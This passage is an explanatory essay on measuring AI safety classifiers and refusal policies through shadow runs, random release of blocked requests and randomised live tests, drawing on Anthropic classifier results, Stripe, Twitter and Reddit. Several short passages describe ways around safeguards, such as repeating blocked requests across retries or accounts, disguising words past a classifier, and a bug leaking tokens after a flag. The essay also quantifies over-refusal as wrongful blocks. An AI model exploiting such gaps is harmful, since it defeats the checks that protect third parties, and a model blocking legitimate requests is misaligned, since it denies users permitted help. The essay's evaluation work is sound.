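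The company also has to decide how long to keep conversations. Recent traffic seems to give the best forecasts, so a few weeks of storage may be enough to compare common errors. Storing conversations for longer would supply more rare cases, but the company would then hold more private conversations, and the oldest would be the least like current use. It could keep only the confirmed rare failures for longer, with their sampling weights, and delete the rest on schedule.

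## Running the new policy silently on live traffic

A shadow run replaces stored conversations with the requests arriving now. The candidate policy judges each request, but its verdict has no effect. For a new classifier, the run has five steps:

1. The system sends the candidate a copy of the request, with the same files, conversation history and account information that the current policy receives.
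2. The current policy decides, and the user gets its answer or its refusal.
3. The candidate scores the request, then the answer as the model writes it.
4. The system logs both verdicts, the candidate's raw scores, the point in the answer at which it would have intervened, and the time it took.
5. Reviewers compare the verdicts, starting with the disagreements.

The raw scores let the company try other thresholds later without a second run. They are less useful if the candidate has two stages, because the second stage scores only what the first stage passes on. To learn what a more sensitive first stage would catch, the company also has to send the second stage a random sample of the remaining traffic.

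### What live traffic adds

A shadow run includes new product features and attacks that started this week, which a replay may miss. It also applies both policies to the same requests at the same moment, so a holiday or a news story can't skew the comparison.

On live traffic, the candidate policy can use information that a stored conversation may lack, such as an estimate of the user's age. It can also use the model's internal activity as the model answers, as the first stage of the system described by Cunningham and colleagues does. A replay would have to run the model again on every stored conversation to recreate that activity.

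A shadow run also measures cost and delay under real load. A classifier that is fast in the lab may time out at the busiest hour of the day, and the company then has to decide whether to let a request through when its check fails. The candidate has to run at production speed on production hardware, because scoring copies of the requests overnight would give the same verdicts but would not measure delays.

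In principle, a company can run the candidate policy on conversations it isn't allowed to keep, by recording only the verdicts. But then nobody can read the conversations where the candidate and the current policy disagree. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring that all traffic on its most capable models, including business traffic, be kept for 30 days. It said it needed the data for safety, to defend against new attacks and find false positives, and ruled out using it to train new models.

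### What a verdict without an effect can't show

Like a replay, a shadow run can't show whether people would rephrase, appeal or leave, because users never see the candidate's blocks. The company should again count each conversation only up to the first disagreement.

A silent run also shares replay's weakness when the new policy is looser than the current one. If only the current policy blocks a request, reviewers have no complete answer to read. The company could have the model write one without sending it to the user, but it still wouldn't know what the user would have done with it.

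A shadow run also doesn't test whether the system blocks what the policy flags. During the trials behind *Constitutional Classifiers*, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A shadow log would have missed this error because it would have shown a correct verdict each time.

A new system prompt or main model takes more computing power to test this way because the company has to generate a second answer to each request, so it would probably test only a small random share of traffic. With agents, the hidden version can't be allowed to send emails, change files or otherwise affect the outside world, so the comparison is reliable only until it first tries to do so.

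### Nineteen conversations

The best-known production figure for this kind of safeguard comes from a sample of conversations, not a shadow run. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic randomly sampled 5,000 conversations from free and paid users of Claude.ai and measured how often the system refused with and without its new classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

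Anthropic reported that this rise was not statistically significant. It computed the error bars from the standard errors of the two refusal rates, as if they came from separate samples. Suppose the model alone refused 2% of the conversations, and 2.38% with the classifiers. The 95% interval for the difference is then

0.0038 ± 1.96 × √( [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.0238 × 0.9762] / 5,000 ) = 0.0038 ± 0.0057

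or from −0.19 to +0.95 percentage points. It includes zero, so on this calculation the rise could be due to chance. The same is true for any starting rate above about 0.8%.

But the two rates probably came from the same conversations. In a separate test on chemistry questions, Anthropic ran the classifiers on the model's existing answers and counted the blocks they added to the model's own refusals. If it did the same here, the classifiers could only add refusals, and all 19 extra ones were their work. The uncertainty is then only about how common such blocks are in the rest of the traffic:

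0.0038 ± 1.96 × √(0.0038 × 0.9962 / 5,000) = 0.0038 ± 0.0017

This interval runs from 0.21 to 0.55 percentage points, or 2,100 to 5,500 extra refusals per million conversations. It excludes zero, so "not statistically significant" was probably too favourable a description. If Anthropic instead generated new answers for the test with classifiers, some of the difference could have come from random variation in the model's own refusals.

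Neither interval shows how many of the 19 refusals were wrongful. Reviewers could have read all 19 in an afternoon, but Anthropic published no count of the wrongful ones.

The figure also covers a narrow policy, since these classifiers looked only for help with chemical weapons. A version made with the same methods for a broader set of weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, and an early prototype refused about 44% of it. Some users are also affected more than the average suggests. In the chemistry test, which used 1,000 conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked an additional 3.4%, nine times the rise in general traffic.

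### The month in shadow

The successor system did go through a shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Its first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, so roughly one in 110 escalated queries ended in a flag. The escalation rate mainly affects how much compute the system uses, since the user still gets an answer if the second stage clears the query.

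Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

| System | Claude model guarded | Production refusal rate | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | Opus 4 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version of that classifier | Opus 4 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
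| Newest system: internal check, then classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

At the 0.05% flag rate, the newest system would have wrongly blocked no more than about 500 of every million queries, even if every flag was a mistake. This rate does not measure how much harm the system missed.

Anthropic's announcement of the new system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries" and as an 87% drop from the original system. But Cunningham and colleagues define the number as the share of all queries that were flagged, and they report no labels that would separate the harmless ones. Most flags may well be wrongful, so the announcement's description could be nearly right, but the shadow run didn't establish it.

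The 87% comes from comparing 0.05% with 0.38%. Other comparisons are just as defensible:

| Earlier figure | Change to 0.050% |
|---|---|
| 1.74%, the 2025 version for a broader set of weapons | 97% lower |
| 0.38 points, the 2025 version for chemical weapons | 87% lower |
| 0.073%, the last generation in the 2026 comparison | 32% lower |
| 0.036%, the two-stage version | 39% higher |

None of these compares two policies on the same traffic. The 2025 figures are shares of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, an eight-query conversation would have a 0.4% chance of at least one flag, slightly more than the 2025 rise. Flags tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the difference in units probably doesn't explain the whole fall, but it could explain much of it.

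The measurement periods also differ. In their appendix, Cunningham and colleagues attribute the production rates to the first week after each system's deployment, but in the main text they attribute the newest system's 0.05% to the month-long shadow run. That month included the winter holidays, when students and laboratories may have asked fewer questions. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gaps, because with a million queries, a rate of 0.05% would have a margin of error of only about 0.004 percentage points.

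Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* explains that Sonnet 4.5 also had blocking classifiers in force throughout. A comparison with those classifiers would therefore have been the most useful result. The published rates don't show how many queries both policies flagged. Suppose the current policy flagged 360 of every million queries and the candidate flagged 500. The candidate would newly block 140 if it flagged everything the current policy did, but it would newly block 500 and release 360 if the two had no flags in common.

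It is also unclear whether the candidate flagged less than the policy it was meant to replace. When Sonnet 4.5 launched, Anthropic said it had already cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers. That would reduce the original 0.38% to 0.038%, which is below the candidate's 0.05%. If those figures are comparable, the reasons to promote the new system were its much lower cost and better resistance to attack, and users may have seen slightly more blocks.

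A low overall flag rate can also hide a large effect on a few customers. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's estimate that its initially hidden safeguard on frontier AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% of their requests. A shadow log can reveal this concentration before the policy affects any customers, if the company counts flags by customer as well as by query.

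### Setting the flag rate in advance

Before a shadow run, the company has to choose the candidate's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set most of theirs to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This involves scoring every conversation and placing the threshold just below the top 0.1% of scores. With 100,000 conversations, it would go just below the hundredth-highest score.

A classifier can always catch more attacks by flagging more of everything, so the researchers hold the flag rate on ordinary conversations constant and measure which classifier catches the most attacks. This makes it fair to compare classifiers whose scores use different scales.

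For the 2025 system, Anthropic used several limits at once. It tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks while meeting three conditions:

- The false-positive rate on WildChat conversations with several turns could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.
- The rate on single-turn WildChat queries could be at most 5%.
- The rate on OR-Bench could rise by at most 5 points.

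Some WildChat users may have asked for something harmful, so a fixed flag rate can include correct blocks as well as wrongful ones. The rate also doesn't carry over to production, where two systems that both started at 0.1% had rates of 0.073% and 0.038%. A shadow run lets the company set the threshold again using scores from its own traffic.

The company can then choose the threshold at which the candidate flags the same number of queries as the current policy. Each policy then also flags the same number of queries that the other doesn't. Suppose each flags 500 queries per million, and 300 of those are the same. Reviewers read the other 200 from each and find 60 harmful queries among the candidate's and 40 among the current policy's. The candidate therefore catches 20 more harmful queries and makes 20 fewer wrongful blocks (140 instead of 160). When the flag rates are equal, missed harms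 and wrongful blocks always rise or fall together by the same amount, so the company doesn't have to decide how many wrongful blocks equal one missed harm.

After that, the company should keep the threshold fixed and let the flag rate move. If harmful requests doubled and the company raised the threshold to hold the rate at 0.05%, it would let some of those requests through.

### Detect-only modes in commercial products

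Companies that build on other firms' models can buy filters with a similar silent setting. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added a detect mode to its Bedrock Guardrails filters in April 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025). Customers can set a filter to block content, mask personal details such as email addresses, or only report what it finds.

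AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a violence filter set to high strength, which reacts even when its confidence is low. In detect mode, the filter reports that it found violence with low confidence but takes no action. A customer who doesn't want to block text flagged with low confidence can lower the strength, repeat the evaluation and turn on blocking once the results look right.

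AWS also offers a separate service that never blocks content. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that the service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check, and the customer decides what to do with it. A customer who stores these scores can compare many thresholds after a single run.

Microsoft's equivalent for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud is a set of annotations that report the severity (safe, low, medium or high) of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and whether the system filtered the content. Microsoft makes these annotations available even for severity levels the customer doesn't block. A customer who blocks medium and high severity can therefore count the low-severity cases to see how many more a stricter setting would block, without changing the current setting.

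The "Annotate only" setting, by contrast, stops the filter from blocking anything, and according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, only customers with special approval can use it. AWS's detect mode also leaves traffic unblocked if a customer applies it to their only filter. For a true shadow run, the customer has to keep the current filter blocking and run the candidate beside it.

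AWS presents detect mode as a way to analyse both false positives and false negatives, but the customer still has to review a sample of unflagged traffic to find the false negatives. The results can also go out of date even if the customer's settings stay the same. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters and recommends continued testing.

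## Letting a random share of blocked cases through

In a random release, the company answers a few randomly chosen requests that the current policy blocks but a new one would allow, to see what happens after users receive an answer. A shadow run can list these requests, but it can't show what would happen if they were answered.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A judge can learn whether a defendant will return to court only by granting bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty, in which past decisions determine which cases get a label. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) traces it to evaluation data that come from the system one wants to improve.

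*Man and machine* (2026) explains that judges may react to things outside a defendant's record, so jailed defendants might have behaved differently from released ones with the same record. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, uses differences between judges instead of assuming that the two groups would behave alike. It takes the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, has the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares the algorithm's failure rate with that judge's. Contraction doesn't work for a classifier with a fixed threshold, because there is no more lenient classifier whose released cases it could use.

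Lenders have the same problem with rejected applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from Monedo, an online lender that had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the normal way.

The researchers also needed the random loans to find out which statistical corrections would work without them. When they judged a scoring model on normally accepted applicants alone, their estimate of its accuracy was off by 0.123, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Reweighting those applicants to resemble everyone who applied did no better (0.128). One likely reason is that reweighting can't account for a kind of applicant the lender always rejects. A method that added estimated default risks for the rejected applicants was off by only 0.011.

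### Mistakes that confirm themselves

The problem gets worse when a company retrains a model on the cases the model let through. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that the retrained model can be as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows, even if nobody's behaviour changes. In their example, every case is good, but the model rejects nine out of ten because of an irrelevant feature. The cases it accepts all turn out well, so retraining reinforces that rule. Retraining with labels for every case would have removed it.

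A biology classifier that blocks every question about viral genomes could have the same problem. If it is trained only on answered conversations, its training data will include no examples of virologists using such answers harmlessly.

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, summarises an earlier result that a fixed threshold can leave later policies worse than necessary, whereas accepting some cases at random makes it possible to learn the best policy. In the lending example in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), rules learned from data gathered under a very strict threshold were useless.

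Searching for harm only where the current policy already finds it creates the opposite problem, because harm in allowed requests goes unnoticed. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled an officer who chooses between two districts in proportion to the crimes already found in each. When the true crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the district with the higher rate. Insurers see fraud only in the claims they investigate, so *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes giving even the least suspicious claims a small chance of investigation. The random sample of allowed requests described earlier can reveal missed harm in the same way.

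### How Stripe releases payments

The payments company Stripe uses random release against card fraud. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk, explained the procedure:

1. A model scores each payment, and the policy decides whether to block it.
2. If the decision is to block, the system draws a random number and lets the payment through with a set probability, at first 5%.
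3. The system logs the score, the release probability, the original decision and what it actually did.
4. Stripe waits about 60 days, because cardholders take time to notice and dispute a fraudulent charge.
5. Each released payment then counts as 1 divided by its release probability. At 5%, it counts as 20.

In Manapat's worked example, the policy would block 100,000 of a million payments. Stripe releases 5,000 of these, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies that 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. The policy also allows 10,000 fraudulent payments, so its recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%.

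Teams can use the same log to test any number of other thresholds or models, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions it runs. They can also train the next model on the logged cases, weighted the same way. In an earlier talk with the same title, Manapat warned that if no blocked cases are let through, a new model learns mainly from the fraud its predecessor missed. It could then fail to recognise the kinds of fraud the old model blocked.

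### What a 1% release would reveal

The weighting used earlier to estimate missed harm also gives the number of wrongful blocks:

W = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if released request i proves legitimate and 0 if it doesn't, and pᵢ is its release probability. Each legitimate request adds 1/pᵢ with probability pᵢ and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds exactly 1. If the company makes a separate draw for each request, the variance is

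Var(W) = Σ yᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ

where this sum runs over all the requests marked for blocking.

At the rates in the million-request example, the current policy would block about 39,000 of 10 million requests, of which 30,000 would be legitimate and 9,000 harmful. Releasing a random 1% of the blocked requests would mean answering about 390, of which about 300 would turn out to be legitimate and about 90 harmful. The estimate of wrongful blocks would then be 300 / 0.01 = 30,000, with a standard error of √(30,000 × 99), or about 1,700.

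The company knows that it marked 39,000 requests for blocking, so it can multiply that number by the legitimate share of the released requests, 77%. This gives the same estimate but lowers the standard error to about 830, because the estimate no longer depends on whether the draw released 370 requests or 410.

The release is much less informative about the harm a looser policy would add. If the current policy blocks everything the candidate blocks, the candidate would newly allow 200 harmful requests in 10 million. A 1% release would include about two of them, so an estimate of the total from that sample would have a standard error of about 140. Reading the roughly 20,000 requests on which the policies disagree would give a far more precise estimate.

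### Releasing fewer of the riskiest cases

Stripe later replaced the uniform 5% with a probability that falls as the fraud score rises. Stripe is least sure about payments just above the threshold, so it learns the most from letting those through, while letting near-certain fraud through mostly costs money. Manapat compared this to a risk team that deliberately allows $10,000 of fraud a month and wants to spend that budget where it is most informative.

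Suppose the 39,000 blocked requests fall into three bands by risk score:

| Risk score | Legitimate | Harmful | Harmful requests answered at a uniform 1% | Falling release probability | Harmful requests answered at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 25,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.5% | 15 |
| Middle | 4,500 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.5% | 10 |
| Highest | 500 | 6,000 | 60 | 0.1% | 6 |
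| Total | 30,000 | 9,000 | 90 | | 31 |

The number of harmful answers drops by two-thirds, while the standard error of W hardly changes (1,740 instead of 1,720). These probabilities are close to optimal for W. For a given standard error, the fewest harmful requests get through if each band's release probability is proportional to the square root of its ratio of legitimate to harmful requests. A company can guess those ratios from earlier reviews. A bad guess makes the release less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate of W.

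The gain is smaller if the company multiplies shares by known totals, as above, but does so separately in each band. Its standard error would then be about 530 with the uniform release and 890 with the falling probabilities. A uniform release of 0.34% would give roughly the same standard error as the falling probabilities and the same 31 harmful answers. For such a company, the better reason to release few high-scoring requests is that they probably include the most dangerous ones.

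Very low probabilities make W unstable. Cutting the highest band's probability from 0.1% to 0.01% would prevent about five more harmful answers, but it would raise the standard error to about 2,700, because a single legitimate request let through from that band would count as 10,000. At Stripe, estimates over a rolling 90-day window jumped whenever one heavily weighted payment entered or left the window.

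If the company releases nothing from the highest band, weighting can't estimate how many blocks there were wrongful. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore assumes, for its exact estimates, that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. From the release alone, the company would know only that the highest band contains between 0 and 6,500 wrongful blocks. For the most serious harms, accepting that uncertainty is better than answering the requests.

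### Why chatbots differ from card payments

Stripe can't identify most fraud until the cardholder complains, because a stolen card number looks like any other. A request to a chatbot contains much more of the evidence. If the text is enough to judge the requests, experts could read the same 390 without answering any and get the same estimate of 30,000 at no risk. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends labelling a random sample of flagged content to estimate precision, which it calls statistically simple even though the judgements are hard.

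A chatbot also has no equivalent of the disputed charge. After a blocked request is let through, somebody still has to decide whether it was legitimate, using the answer and whatever the user wrote next. Those later messages can help, for example if a person who asked about a toxin goes on to ask for help with a safety data sheet, but they may not settle intent. In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning biological activity over 30 days of use. The company could not be certain whether the people behind them intended harm, according to *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, CNN, 2026). What people do away from the chat is even harder to observe.

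Letting a random share of blocked cases through is better suited to measuring how a block affects people. Because chance decides who gets an answer, the company can compare how many users leave, rephrase or complain when they get an answer and when they are blocked. Kireyev had to infer such effects from the randomness in models' wording.

Attackers can also exploit random release. If each blocked request has a separate 1% chance of release, someone who sends the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Manapat recommends releasing or blocking a whole payment session together, because a fraudster's repeated attempts aren't independent. A chatbot company would have to go further and make one random choice per user for the whole test, although a person with 100 accounts would still have a 63% chance.

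The biggest difference is the size of the worst loss. A fraudulent payment costs a known amount, which Stripe can budget for. Suppose one blocked request a week would, if answered, be a serious step towards a biological weapon. Releasing a random 1% of blocked requests would probably not let that request through in any given week, but the chance of answering at least one over a year would be 41%.

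### Where release is defensible

Random release makes sense when the worst plausible result of one answer is minor and the company needs to know something it can't learn by reading the request. Blocked requests for song lyrics and crude jokes meet the first condition. So do many of the low-risk cybersecurity requests that Anthropic blocks as part of its safety margin, especially those that score just above the threshold. Requests about drug doses are harder to justify releasing, since a wrong answer could injure the user. Companies should not randomly release answers that might help with mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical systems or suicide, whatever the statistical benefit. A user's consent would not protect third parties whom an answer might hurt.

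For those categories, expert review is the main substitute. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often can't solve the selective labels problem, and proposes using experts' consistent judgements to fill in some of the missing labels. A company could similarly accept the reviewers' label where they reliably agree and report the disputed cases separately. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) makes a similar split in neurology, applying ordinary accuracy measures to patients whose outcome is certain and relying on doctors' estimates of what would have happened to the others. Such estimates can be wrong in ways nobody can check. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that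 every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that the data can't verify.

The company can also have the main model answer blocked requests without showing users the answers, to see how much help the blocks prevented. This can be hard to judge from the request alone, since an alarming request may produce only textbook information and a vague one may produce a working method. The company would have to restrict access to the hidden answers and delete them quickly, because stored weapons instructions are a hazard. Where the policy uses a fallback model, the user's reaction to the weaker answer gives some further evidence at no extra risk.

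Verified-user programmes come closest to actually letting blocked cases through. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* reduces blocking for security professionals whose work, such as malware analysis, would otherwise trigger the classifiers. It has had three tiers since October 2026, and individuals can apply only for the lowest. By default, members must accept data retention and human review of automated safety flags. Unless members are exempt from data retention, Anthropic could therefore run its standard classifier on their traffic without acting on the results, and read what followed the requests it would have blocked.

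OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, refuse less only when the organisation is in the stricter of two tiers and Daybreak is switched on for the request. Some blocks remain even for approved users. In its earlier programme for vetted defenders, OpenAI still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems.

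Verified users are not a random sample of the people a policy blocks. Their requests probably include less misuse than the rest, because they have passed a background check and know the company may be watching. If 98% of their blocked requests were legitimate, the share among everyone else could still be 77% or lower. Students and hobbyists who never apply for verification would not appear in the data.

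## Randomised tests on live users

A randomised live test assigns the candidate policy by chance, whereas people in a verification programme have chosen to apply. A random release shows only how people react when the company lifts a block, but a live test also shows how they react to a new block or warning, including whether they rephrase, explain themselves, give up or come back the next week.

The most detailed published examples come from social media, where companies have tested warnings and filters on hundreds of thousands of people.

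### Twitter's prompt before an offensive reply

In early 2021, Twitter tested a prompt that asked users to reconsider an offensive reply before posting it. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) report on 219,052 users over six weeks in *Reconsidering Tweets*. The first time a user wrote an English reply that a classifier scored as offensive, Twitter randomly assigned that user to the treatment or control group. Users in the treatment group saw the prompt at most twice a day, and could edit the reply, delete it or send it anyway.

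Users in the treatment group sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Over the whole test they averaged 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. Their total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompt doesn't seem to have driven people out of conversations.

Twitter could have used a replay to count the prompts, but not to measure how people behaved afterwards. In the treatment group, 4.3% fewer people wrote a second offensive reply than in the control group, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. The prompt also affected people outside the test. Their answers to prompted replies were offensive 2.9% of the time, compared with 3.1% for answers to equivalent replies in the control group.

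One weakness is that the classifier that triggered the prompt also measured the result. When the researchers read 100 edited replies, they judged 60 just as offensive as before, including 18 in which the user had disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. If the classifier scores disguised words lower, part of the 6.4% may come from people who learned to evade the classifier. A company testing a new safety classifier should therefore use a different grader to measure the outcome.

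### Reddit's guidance for people writing posts

Reddit's Post Guidance checks a post while the user is writing it. Volunteer moderators set the rules, such as requiring every title to end in a question mark, and the software shows a message or prevents submission if a draft breaks one. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 97,616 people in 33 communities over 63 days in 2023. Each person entered the test when they opened the page for drafting a post, and the researchers followed them for 28 days.

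| Outcome | Change with Post Guidance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Posts started | −5.7% | −7.8% to −3.5% |
| Posts submitted | −13.0% | −15.8% to −10.2% |
| Posts that survived 72 hours | +5.8% | +0.6% to +11.2% |
| Automatic removals | −34.9% | −37.0% to −32.8% |
| Removals by moderators | +2.7% | −1.7% to +7.2% |
| Reports from other users | −9.4% | −14.4% to −4.1% |

(The paper's list of definitions gives 24 hours for survival, not 72.)

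The control group submitted 53,500 posts, of which 43% stayed up. The treatment group submitted 46,522, of which 53% stayed up. The feature would have looked like a failure if Reddit had judged it by the number of posts submitted. It isn't clear from these counts how many of the roughly 7,000 missing posts would have broken a rule and how many were legitimate posts that people gave up on. The abandoned legitimate posts are equivalent to wrongful blocks, and someone would have to read the drafts to count them.

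Moderators removed about as many posts as before, perhaps because two effects cancelled out. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the messages stopped some rule-breaking posts but also showed other people which word to disguise.

The communities had volunteered, the test covered only desktop users, and results varied widely between communities. The 5.8% is therefore an average for these 33 communities, and its interval almost reaches zero.

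Later tests by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, used similar prompts. Its Reference Check asks people who add text to an article to cite a source. According to *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*, users who saw it were 2.2 times as likely to publish new text that had a reference and that no other editor undid within 48 hours.

### An advertising filter with missing sample sizes

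The Chinese technology company Tencent ran a test closer to a change of safety classifier. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reviewing advertisements after the rules change. The system retrains a model on old cases whose labels may be out of date, using debate between other models over whether each advertisement breaks the new rules. Tencent sent "a small amount" of its traffic to the new system and the rest to the existing one.

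| | Existing system | ARGUS | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations that got through | 1.42% | 0.92% | −35.2% |
| False positives | 0.35% | 0.32% | −8.5% |
| Advertisements processed without a person | 68.5% | 76.2% | +11.2% |

Human reviewers checked for both kinds of error, which is better than using the classifier to measure its own errors. But Ji and colleagues give no sample sizes, confidence intervals or duration, and they don't say whether they randomised by advertisement or by advertiser.

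Under the earlier sample-size formula, a test with two equal groups would need about 7,300 checked advertisements in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in violations, and about 580,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting the fall in false positives. Reviewers would have had to check about 285,000 in each group even to make the observed fall in false positives just significant. The fall in violations may well be real, but the false-positive figures are better read as showing no obvious increase.

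### No published test for chatbots

As of December 2026, no AI company appears to have published a randomised live test comparing two refusal policies for a chatbot or agent. Companies may have run such tests privately.

Kireyev gives two reasons why randomised tests of safety policies on live users are rare. First, testing a looser policy means deliberately answering risky requests that the company would otherwise refuse. Second, businesses that build on another firm's model usually can't change only its refusals. Switching to a different model also changes the abilities, style, speed and cost, so they can't tell which change users reacted to.

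The MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes a randomised trial of how using a chatbot affects wellbeing, but the trial did not compare safeguards. Safety researchers then suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, some employees thought the research was too small and not rigorously designed, and the company set the idea aside for months. OpenAI later announced the reminders in *Optimizing ChatGPT*. Reminders are easier to test than refusals because neither group in the trial gets a dangerous answer.

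The same is true of many responses to people in distress. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) used a scripted user to examine how chatbots respond when someone with suicidal thoughts turns down a suggestion to seek help. It calls for experiments on whether different responses lead more people to get help.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), about 480 recruited participants rated different styles of refusal. The chatbot's response explained about 22% of the variation in their ethical judgements, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. Surveys like this can't replace live tests, because people who rate a conversation may not behave as they would if the chatbot had refused a question of their own. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025) used simulated users instead, partly because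 researchers have so little control over real platforms. Simulated users can help a company choose what to test, but someone still has to check that they behave like people.

The social media tests show how to run an experiment on chatbot users, but their percentages shouldn't be applied to chatbots. Even two groups using the same chatbot can react differently. Without running an experiment, Kireyev estimated that continued use dropped by 7.6 percentage points after a GPT-4o refusal in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a pool of riskier conversations.

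### What to randomise

The company can assign a policy to each request separately, or apply one policy to a whole conversation, account, organisation or region. Larger units give users a more consistent experience and reduce the influence of one group on the other, but they need more traffic.

| Unit | What the user experiences | How the groups mix | Traffic needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The same question may get a refusal and then an answer | Any retry can fall under the other policy | Least |
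| Conversation | The rules stay the same until the user opens a new chat | A new chat may bring the other policy | A little more |
| Account | The rules stay the same throughout the test | Some people have several accounts or share what they learn | More |
| Organisation | Colleagues have the same rules | Mostly through contact between organisations | Much more |
| Region | Everyone in the area has the same rules | Mostly through travel and online contact | Most, and there may be too few regions |

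Randomly assigning each request to a policy works well for measuring a classifier's delay, but badly for measuring users' reactions. With an even split, someone who sends the same request three times has an 87.5% chance of reaching the looser policy at least once. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations that Kireyev studied, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. These empty messages made the model try again, and it often gave the answer it had refused. In a test that assigned each request separately, each of these retries would also be randomly assigned to a policy again. The company also couldn't tell which policy led a user to leave.

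Randomising by account solves most of this, and both Twitter and Reddit did it. The analysis then also has to use the account as its unit. Kireyev's estimate for those GPT-3.5 users, based on 29,936 conversations, looked significant when he treated each conversation as independent. But the conversations came from 10,130 users, and accounting for this made the standard error 6.55 times as large, so the result was no longer distinguishable from zero. The conversations gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones would have.

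For business customers, it is usually better to randomise by organisation. Colleagues share prompts, and a developer can't easily fix an application if the rules differ between two of its accounts. Randomising this way can require much more traffic. Suppose each organisation sends 2,000 requests, and the correlation between requests from the same organisation is 0.01. By the earlier clustering formula, the required sample is 21 times larger, so the 7,800 requests per arm needed to detect the fall in wrongful blocks become about 164,000, from 82 organisations.

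When a test randomises by region, extra traffic soon stops helping because the regions differ. Suppose a company has five regions in each arm, and their underlying rates of missed harm have a standard deviation of 0.003 percentage points. The difference between the arms then has a standard error of at least 0.0019 points, however many requests each region sends. The candidate in the million-request example raises missed harm by 0.002 points, so the test would have little chance of detecting it. Randomising by region makes sense mainly when people influence one another so much that smaller units would give misleading results.

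### Counting the people a change can affect

Most users will never send a request on which the two policies disagree. Including them in the comparison adds noise and dilutes the effect. The Wikimedia Foundation's plan for testing Paste Check, which asks people whether they wrote the text they have pasted, deals with this by counting edits in both groups from the point where the check appeared or would have appeared.

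The reduction in sample size depends on how often the change has an effect. The Wikimedia Foundation reports that Reference Check appeared in 42.4% of the new-text edits that newer editors published in one test, and Tone Check, which flags promotional language, in 9%. If the variation between edits is similar, a comparison of all edits would need about 2.4 times as many edits as one limited to those where Reference Check appeared, and about 11 times as many for Tone Check. In the million-request example, the policies disagree on 2,018 requests, so the factor would be about 500 if each request came from a different user.

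A chatbot company can run both policies on every request, apply only the one assigned to that user, and track each user from the first request where the policies give different results. As in a replay, later differences aren't comparable between the two groups.

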